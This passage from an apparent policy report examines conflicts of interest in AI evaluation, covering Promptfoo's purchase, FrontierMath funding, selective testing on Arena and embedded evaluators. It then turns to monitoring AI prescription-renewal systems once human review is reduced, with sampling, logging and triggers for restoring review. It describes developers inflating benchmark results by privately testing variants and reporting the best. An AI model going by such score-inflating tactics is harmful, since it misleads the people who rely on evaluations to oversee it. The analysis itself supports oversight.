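| Seller of the product that would replace the reviewer | The reviewers in the comparison get too little time or training, so their check looks worthless. |
| Evaluator who hopes for repeat business | Doubtful renewals count as acceptable, and the conclusion sounds warmer than the numbers deserve. |

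Conflicts of interest can bias published evidence even when every reported number is correct. If dropping review really adds one percentage point of errors, a well-run trial with a one-point margin has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing. A vendor that ran ten such trials would have a 22% chance of at least one pass, and could publish only its best result.

### Developers that buy evaluation companies

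On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for red-teaming AI applications, or attacking them with hostile inputs to find their weaknesses. Promptfoo had 23 staff, but *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by its founders Webster and D'Angelo, says that more than 350,000 developers have used its tools, as have teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

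Promptfoo's founders promised that the software would remain open source and keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project. Neither announcement mentions any protection for Promptfoo's independence, such as a separate board or a right to publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI's models.

OpenAI plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, along with reports that help customers document their testing and oversight. A bank could then get its agent, the agent's tests and the record of those tests from one supplier. If the built-in tests happened to omit a kind of manipulation that OpenAI's models are bad at resisting, the report would not show that weakness, and the bank might treat the report as a reason to check less of the agent's work.

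A good argument for the purchase is that Promptfoo's engineers will have access to OpenAI's research on how its models work internally, so they may find faults earlier than an outsider could. The purchase makes the tool more useful for building a safe agent, but less convincing to anyone else as proof that the agent is safe.

TechCrunch reported in 2025 that OpenAI had hired the team behind Context.ai and Anthropic had hired the team behind Humanloop. Both start-ups made tools for evaluating language-model applications. That June, Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, which press accounts put at 49%. Scale sells training data to AI developers and runs leaderboards that rank their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluators, uses Scale as its example of a company that privately curates the test behind its leaderboard. Customers have to trust that such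 a company doesn't sell data resembling its test questions.

Companies other than model developers also buy evaluation firms. Dina (2026) reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that in September 2026 Beacon bought Haize Labs, which tests the reliability of AI systems, and planned to apply its work to 45 software companies. Those companies' software may well improve, but their customers can't treat a Haize test of it as independent.

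### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also have a conflict of interest if it funds a test used to evaluate its own models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public after the announcement.

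Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received that permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement.

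OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the materials, but this was a "verbal agreement", according to Epoch's reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he added that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

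When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But a buyer who had relied on the 25% would have expected far too much of the released version.

Keeping some solutions from the funder is a good safeguard, but 50 problems are too few to reveal anything but a large distortion. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has and 16% of the other 50, chance alone could easily explain the gap.

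Keeping a test secret also limits who can find its mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. But for a later collection of unsolved problems, Epoch offers the programs that check solutions to anyone for a fee and commits not to give any one company exclusive access, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch still depends on money from the companies it tests, but under these terms no single company gets an advantage over the rest.

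The same thing could happen with tests of human review. If the seller of a prescription system commissioned the only good set of difficult renewal cases and owned the answers, it could use them to prepare its system, while its rivals couldn't. Regulators might then think the system was safer when it was only better prepared for the test.

### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by asking members of the public to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A language model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

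*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories in the same period.

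To see what a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclose an interest of their own. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.

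LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that such testing was open to every developer, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them could be noise. LMArena also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points. According to its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the size of that effect came entirely from a number the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in.

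Part of this disagreement comes from how many votes each model has. If every score has a random error with a standard deviation of σ points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 2σ too high on average. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, so σ was about 11 and the best of 27 would gain about 20 points. For 50 identical models the gain is about 2.25σ, so the operators' figure of 11 points implies a σ of about 5, which is plausible for models with more votes. The operators are right that this kind of luck fades after release, and the study's figure of 100 points looks much too high for identical models.

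But developers test variants that really differ. The best of them can keep its lead however many people vote, and it may be best only at pleasing voters. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in which the operators said Meta should have made this clearer. He was disappointed that the operators' first reply to the study didn't address this kind of cherry-picking.

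The operators promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of variants.

A vendor can also test several versions of a system privately and report only the best score, and nobody will know. Suppose it tries ten sets of instructions for its prescription system on the same 500 cases, and each has a true accuracy of 95%. The best will score about 96.5% on average. The vendor's error rate then looks like 3.5% instead of 5%, which could decide whether a clinic keeps its doctors' check. Running the chosen version once on new cases removes the problem.

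Arena also earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, as Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Arena therefore ranks companies whose repeat business it needs. This doesn't mean that it favours them, and it would soon lose customers if people stopped trusting its leaderboard.

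### Evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company it evaluates. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source of funding exists yet.

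Accenture is also a business partner and large customer of Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc reports that no organisation uses Anthropic's coding product on a larger scale than Accenture. If Accenture found a serious fault in Claude, it would be in a product that its own consultants recommend to clients.

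On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argue that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that payment should not depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The signatories also want several evaluators at each company, protection from retaliation, and time-limited redactions.

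Publication has been the most contested point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable, but details that are trade secrets can also be essential to judging a risk.

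*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI replied to the Reuters report. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts it makes. METR had the same right to disclose large cuts in its October assessment of Anthropic.

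An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if the company it evaluates pays it nothing. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees. These donations were unrestricted, and no AI company paid Transluce directly, but more than a third of its income came from people who probably own shares in companies it might criticise.

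*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that conflicts of interest are common among AI evaluators, because they share donors and hire staff from one another and from AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checks in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation, miss recent employment and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of future access. An evaluator could satisfy every rule on ownership and payment while its lead researcher was negotiating a job with the company being evaluated. Bak-Coleman would need other evidence to show that these incentives have changed any particular finding.

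### What sponsorship does to medical studies

Medicine has much better evidence on the size of such effects. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results. The review found no clear difference in results on harm, but it had only four papers on that question.

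The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A regulator that checked only these measures would miss the difference. The difference may come from decisions that the measures don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that they already expect to work, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

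Withholding studies can have an even larger effect. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared published articles with the results of 74 trials that manufacturers had to submit to the FDA. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. Doctors who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded. The FDA could see that the true figure was 51% because it also had records of the unpublished trials.

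These figures don't transfer directly to AI, but a clinic that finds ten studies favouring an end to human review should ask how many other studies the vendors started.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP paid for the certification. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

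TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), it never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants in that period. Records of silicone purchases could have exposed the fraud.

Payment by the manufacturer is only part of the explanation. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it too, and the court held that EU law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or examine records unless there were signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A certifier paid by the manufacturer has little reason to do more than the law requires, since extra inspections cost money and may annoy a client who can switch to another certifier. The EU has since required notified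 bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

Similarly, an assessor who checks an AI provider's documents before sale and then visits by appointment may never see the version or settings that customers use.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest comes from Gujarat, India, where certain polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years.

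They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, small particles that harm the lungs, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. About 29% of readings across all pollutants wrongly showed that a plant complied.

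The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its rules.

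The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. An auditor's reading is also easier to check than a judgment about a prescription, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again. Two experts may disagree about whether a renewal was wrong, which makes an evaluator's leniency harder to notice.

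### People who gain if review stays

Doctors, radiologists and loan officers also have a stake, since they may lose work or income if a study supports ending human review, and they are often the ones who judge the AI's output. Suppose 2% of a system's prescription renewals are clearly wrong and another 4% are debatable. Doctors who fear for their jobs might report an error rate of 6%, while experts chosen by the vendor might report 2%. Both groups could sincerely believe their figures, because they disagree only about whether the debatable renewals are errors.

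Professions have used safety rules to protect their business before. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court noted that few of the complaints behind the letters mentioned possible harm to customers and most concerned low prices. Doctors' warnings about AI renewals may be right whatever the motive, but a regulator should ask doctors for the same kind of evidence that it asks of vendors. It should also keep the experts who mark the cases from knowing whether a doctor or an AI decided each one.

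Sellers of oversight software gain most when a study finds that human reviewers miss many errors but AI still can't work unsupervised. A company that sells an AI monitor could get this result by planting errors that its product recognises and people overlook. A clinic testing the monitor can guard against this by taking the errors from its own records. Companies that sell audits and compliance advice likewise gain from rules that require more of these services.

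Regulators usually own no shares in the companies they evaluate, but they have targets to meet. An office that a legislature created to attract AI companies may look like a failure if every trial ends with the doctors still in place. Utah's advisory group also includes people from business and venture capital. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected their figures but kept their conclusion. Regulators can also be biased toward caution, because the public will blame them for a patient whom an AI harmed but seldom for one who went without a drug while waiting for a doctor. An office can reduce both biases by publishing, before a trial starts,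 which results would lead it to expand or stop the trial.

### How well the remedies work

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but experiments suggest that it works poorly by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average. When they had to disclose this incentive, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

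Disclosing funding may also lead readers to discount good studies along with bad ones. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues showed 269 physicians summaries of trials of invented drugs. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when a government agency had, even if the trial was rigorous. Disclosure is still worth requiring because readers can't correct for a conflict they don't know about.

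Random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks have the strongest support, from the Gujarat experiment, but only in combination. Random assignment may send a specialist in loans to test a prescription system. With pooled fees, an evaluator no longer depends on one client, but somebody has to set the fee, and companies may lobby for one too low to pay for thorough work. Re-checks can catch a lenient evaluator only if the original cases and outputs still exist. None of the three removes an evaluator's incentive to please a company they hope to work for.

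Registering a protocol makes it harder to hide studies or change the measure of success afterwards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large American trials on heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register trials in advance, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things also changed, such as the quality of existing treatments, so registration may not explain the whole difference. A vendor can also register an easy test, so someone independent needs to read the protocol while there is still time to change it.

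Open test code lets others look for mistakes and run the same tests on a rival's product. If OpenAI keeps Promptfoo's code open, as it promised, a bank will be able to do both. But open code can't show which tests the owner decided not to write. The test cases are better kept private, or at least replaced often, so that they don't end up in models' training data.

Scoring outputs with several unrelated models reduces the advantage a model may get when its own maker's model scores it. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of three smaller models from different developers matched human judgments better than one large model did, and showed less favouritism. The researchers worked at Cohere, which made one of the three models. But such a panel is less independent than it looks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in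 Large Language Models* that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Human experts therefore still have to score a sample of the outputs.

A ban on AI developers owning evaluation tools would keep them from controlling the tools used to judge their own products. No experiment has tested such a ban for AI evaluators. It would have stopped OpenAI from buying Promptfoo but not Anthropic from hiring Accenture, since neither Anthropic nor Accenture owns the other. A ban could also discourage people from founding evaluation companies, because selling to a large developer is one of the main ways founders and investors make money. A narrower rule seems better. It would let a developer own a testing tool, but regulators would not accept the tool's results about that developer's products unless someone independent had reproduced them.

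### Discounting a conflicted study

When a study has a conflict of interest, a regulator can find out which decisions the interested party controlled and redo those, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole study.

Suppose a vendor pays for a randomised trial of its prescription system, in which doctors check 5,000 renewals and another 5,000 go unchecked. The trial passes if its results rule out an increase in the error rate of more than one percentage point without review. An outside statistician randomly assigns the renewals, but the vendor chooses the experts who mark the results, and those experts know which renewals a doctor has checked. They record 100 errors with review and 110 without. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +0.8, so the trial passes.

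The regulator has no reason to doubt the assignment or the clinics' records, so it redoes only the marking. Independent experts who can't tell which group a renewal came from recheck all 210 recorded errors and confirm them. They also re-mark 1,000 randomly chosen renewals from each group, all of which the vendor's experts had passed, and find three errors in the group with review and nine in the group without it.

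| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the vendor's experts recorded | 100 | 110 |
| Further errors, scaled up from the sample | about 15 | about 44 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The difference is now about 0.8 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to +1.7, so the trial no longer passes, and the vendor has not shown, as it must, that dropping review is safe enough. This doesn't prove that ending review is unsafe. It also doesn't prove that the vendor's experts were biased, since 12 errors is a small number and the gap between three and nine could be chance. The second marking takes about 184 hours at five minutes a case, compared with 833 hours to mark all 10,000 renewals again.

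Re-marking can't repair every fault. If the vendor had chosen which patients entered the trial and kept no record of the others, the regulator couldn't re-mark the missing cases and should reject the result.

In 2015, the European Medicines Agency decided that it could not rely on studies from a site run by GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that drug makers paid to test generic medicines. Inspectors had found that staff there had manipulated heart recordings over at least five years. The agency recommended suspending about 700 products, counting each form and strength separately, although it had no evidence that any of them had harmed anyone. More than 300 others stayed on the market because their makers had enough supporting data from elsewhere.

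## Monitoring after review is reduced, and restoring it

A clinic that stops checking an AI system's prescription renewals relies on past evidence, and the conditions behind that evidence can change. The clinic may take on a nursing home whose residents each use ten drugs. Patients may learn which answers get a quick renewal, and the vendor may replace the model. Pharmacists who used to phone about odd prescriptions may come to trust the system and stop. Any of these changes can raise the error rate without anyone deciding to accept more errors.

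Ending review also removes the people most likely to report errors. Once doctors stop checking, the clinic's records may show hardly any errors, even if the real number has doubled. Many health organisations already know little about their AI systems' errors. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is small, but most of the respondents have jobs that require them to know about such errors.

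### What a sample can detect

One alternative to full review is to check a sample, such as the 5% to 10% of renewals checked in the last phase of Utah's contract with Doctronic. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month at a clinic, with a grave error in one decision in 1,000, and experts check a random 10%. The clinic can expect about one grave error a month, but the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

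The experts have to check about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one grave error. That takes two and a half years, during which the system makes about 30 such errors. If the experts recognise only 40% of the grave errors they check, they need more than six years to have a 95% chance of recognising one.

The clinic can do much better with the same 100 checks. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 decisions concern high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, and 80% of grave errors occur among them. The experts could check 70 of those 100 decisions and 30 of the other 900. The clinic can also follow what happens to all its patients. If half of all grave errors put someone in hospital and one in ten leads to a complaint, the chances improve as follows.

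| What the clinic does each month | Chance of finding at least one grave error |
|---|---|
| Checks 100 random decisions | 10% |
| Checks 70 high-risk decisions and 30 others | 43% |
| Also reads the file of every patient who goes into hospital | 54% |
| Also invites and investigates complaints | 55% |

Even perfect checks would find a grave error in only 63% of months, because the other months don't contain one. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the experts recognise every grave error they see and that the three methods find errors independently. In practice, experts miss some grave errors, and the methods aren't fully independent because a patient who ends up in hospital is also more likely to complain.

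A doctor has to read the file of each patient admitted to hospital with bleeding and judge whether the prescription renewal contributed, because a count of admissions won't reveal a small increase. If five patients a month are admitted anyway, one more every two months won't stand out. Reading five or six files a month is not much work. Complaints help only if patients know that an AI system made the decision and where to complain.

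Checking more of the risky cases also means that an error among the other 900 decisions has a 3% chance of being checked instead of 10%, so the clinic may be slow to notice a fault among decisions it thought were safe. The clinic also has to calculate its error rate differently. If the experts find seven errors among the 70 high-risk decisions and none among the other 30, the clinic's estimated error rate is about 1%, not 7%, because only a tenth of its decisions involve high-risk drugs.

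### Monitoring duties in the EU and the United States

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring should be proportionate to the system's risks. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 14, on human oversight, so a provider should in principle find out whether people can still oversee the system, as well as whether its outputs are accurate.

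The provider must also write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The Commission must adopt guidance with a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for Annex III systems. Providers of AI in many regulated products can add the monitoring to what product law already requires, and financial institutions have a similar option for systems such as credit scoring.

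Under Article 72, the data may come from deployers or other sources. A provider whose customers have stopped checking outputs may therefore receive little except complaints. A clinic and its vendor can prevent this with a contract that requires the clinic to send the vendor the results of its monthly sample.

Providers also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Openlayer, which sells monitoring software, the deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the impact is widespread. Because the deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware, a provider that hears of few errors will have few to report.

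The US FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device it has already sold. But the agency regards this power as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) by the think tank Paragon Health Institute. Paragon wants to focus monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable because of how they work, using data from hospitals. Such devices would probably include most language models.

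Some manufacturers think their existing quality systems, which include complaint handling, are enough for monitoring. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the endoscope maker Olympus making this argument. Complaint handling suits AI renewals less well than it suits endoscopes, because a doctor will notice a faulty endoscope while using it, but few patients know which question the system should have asked them.

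The FDA has hired ECRI to build a national system for monitoring AI in clinical use (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). Participating hospitals will contribute more than 12 months of data, and ECRI will publish dashboards and evaluations. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are some way off. The American Hospital Association has warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technology for monitoring (24x7, *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*). These hospitals may therefore not join, and the dashboards could miss the places where a fault would go unnoticed longest.

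Rules for generative AI are less settled. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers monitoring after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's framework as rating a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Removing a doctor's check makes a device more independent even if the software stays the same, so the framework should treat that change as an increase in risk. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

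### Software updates and old evidence

The FDA lets device manufacturers agree some updates with it in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the company lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The agency reviews this plan along with the device application (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The company can then make the listed changes without applying again. Other changes can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). An international forum of device regulators has since issued guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

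For example, a company could plan to retrain its renewal system every quarter and release the new version only if it passes a set test on new cases. The FDA would see the test before anyone knew the result, which makes it harder for the company to choose an easy one later. But removing a reviewer changes how people use the device, and a plan for retraining software doesn't obviously cover that, so a company that wants this change should ask for it openly.

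Even an update that the FDA has agreed to can make a clinic's own evidence out of date. The clinic can check how much an update matters by running both versions on the same cases and counting the decisions that differ. If the versions disagree on ten of 10,000 renewals, the update added at most ten errors, which would raise the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, and experts can read all ten cases in an hour. If they disagree on 400, the error rate could have risen by up to four points, and the clinic should not rely on its old error rate until experts have checked those cases.

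This comparison works for a system that reads fixed records, but not for a conversational one, which may ask patients different questions after an update. When a conversational system gets a new underlying model, the earlier evidence should no longer count, and doctors should go back to checking renewals before they go out. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message shouldn't have this effect, but small updates can add up, so the clinic should compare each version with the one it originally tested.

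### Logs that show whether anyone could intervene

After an error has harmed a patient, a regulator may want to know whether anyone could have stopped it. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log can't answer this, because it records that the system acted, when, and whether it had permission, but not whether a person had the authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to do so. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help, because this proves only that nobody altered it.

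Suppose a log shows only that the system approved a renewal at 9:02 and sent it to the pharmacy a second later. It seems that no doctor had a chance to stop it. If the log also shows that a doctor with the power to cancel renewals could see this one from 9:02, and that the pharmacy dispensed the drug at 11:40, the doctor seems to have had more than two and a half hours. But if 300 other renewals reached the same doctor in that time, the doctor had only about 30 seconds for each.

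To let a regulator judge this, the log of each decision should contain:

- the version of the system, the information it had and what it decided;
- who had the authority to stop the decision, and whether that person was on duty;
- when that person could first see it, and when it became too late to stop;
- how many other decisions the person had to deal with in that time;
- what the person did, if anything.

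Janssen claims only that such details are necessary. A complete log can still be false, and a doctor with plenty of time can still make a bad decision. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer questions like this one from different kinds of log, but had no results as of July 2026.

How long the deployer keeps the log also matters. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but some harms take longer to appear. The MASAI trial needed up to two years of follow-up to identify missed breast cancers. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would by then have no record of who could have intervened.

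### Triggers for bringing review back

A clinic should decide what would make it restore review before it reduces review. Once it has got used to the savings, it will be tempted to explain a bad month away. Its rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The system makes one grave error | Doctors check every renewal for that class of drug, starting the same day |
| Experts find five or more errors in a month's random sample of 100 | They check 300 more cases, and full review returns if the error rate is above a preset limit |
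| An update changes more than a preset share of decisions | Full review returns until there is new evidence |
| The monthly sample is late or incomplete | Full review returns until the experts have finished it |

The second trigger leads to more checking first because a sample of 100 cases can't reliably show whether the error rate has changed. If the system's usual error rate is 2%, chance alone will produce five or more errors in about one month in 20. If the rate doubles to 4%, the trigger will go off in only 37% of months. Lowering the trigger to four errors raises that to 57%, but also causes a false alarm about every seven months. The clinic could instead combine three months of samples. A trigger of 11 errors in 300 cases gives a false alarm about 4% of the time and detects the doubling about 65% of the time, but the clinic has to wait longer for the result.

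The last trigger is there because a clinic that finds errors may lose its savings, which gives it a reason not to look.

A named person should be able to stop the system without asking the vendor or the finance department, and a deputy should be able to do so when that person is away. Neither should earn a bonus that depends on the savings from reduced review. Trading firms must be able to cancel an algorithm's open orders immediately. Stopping a prescription-renewal system is harder because patients still need their drugs, so someone has to take over the renewals.

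Permission to work with less review should also expire, as NICE's three-year permission for DERM does. If nobody presents new evidence by the expiry date, review returns automatically. A regulator that is late with its decision could grant a short extension to clinics that applied in time, so patients don't suffer from the delay.

Clinics should report grave errors to the vendor, the regulator and other users of the same version, including those a pharmacist caught in time. If a fault causes one grave error a month at each of 50 clinics, and each clinic has a 10% chance of noticing its own, a clinic working alone may take most of a year to find the fault. Together, the 50 clinics would notice about five errors in the first month.

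### Whether reviewers lose their skill

These rules work only if reviewers can still do the job when the clinic calls them back. The more a system does by itself, the less practice people get at handling its failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies it to AI agents.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for spotting growths. The AI was on only some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months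 before the AI was introduced.

The share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

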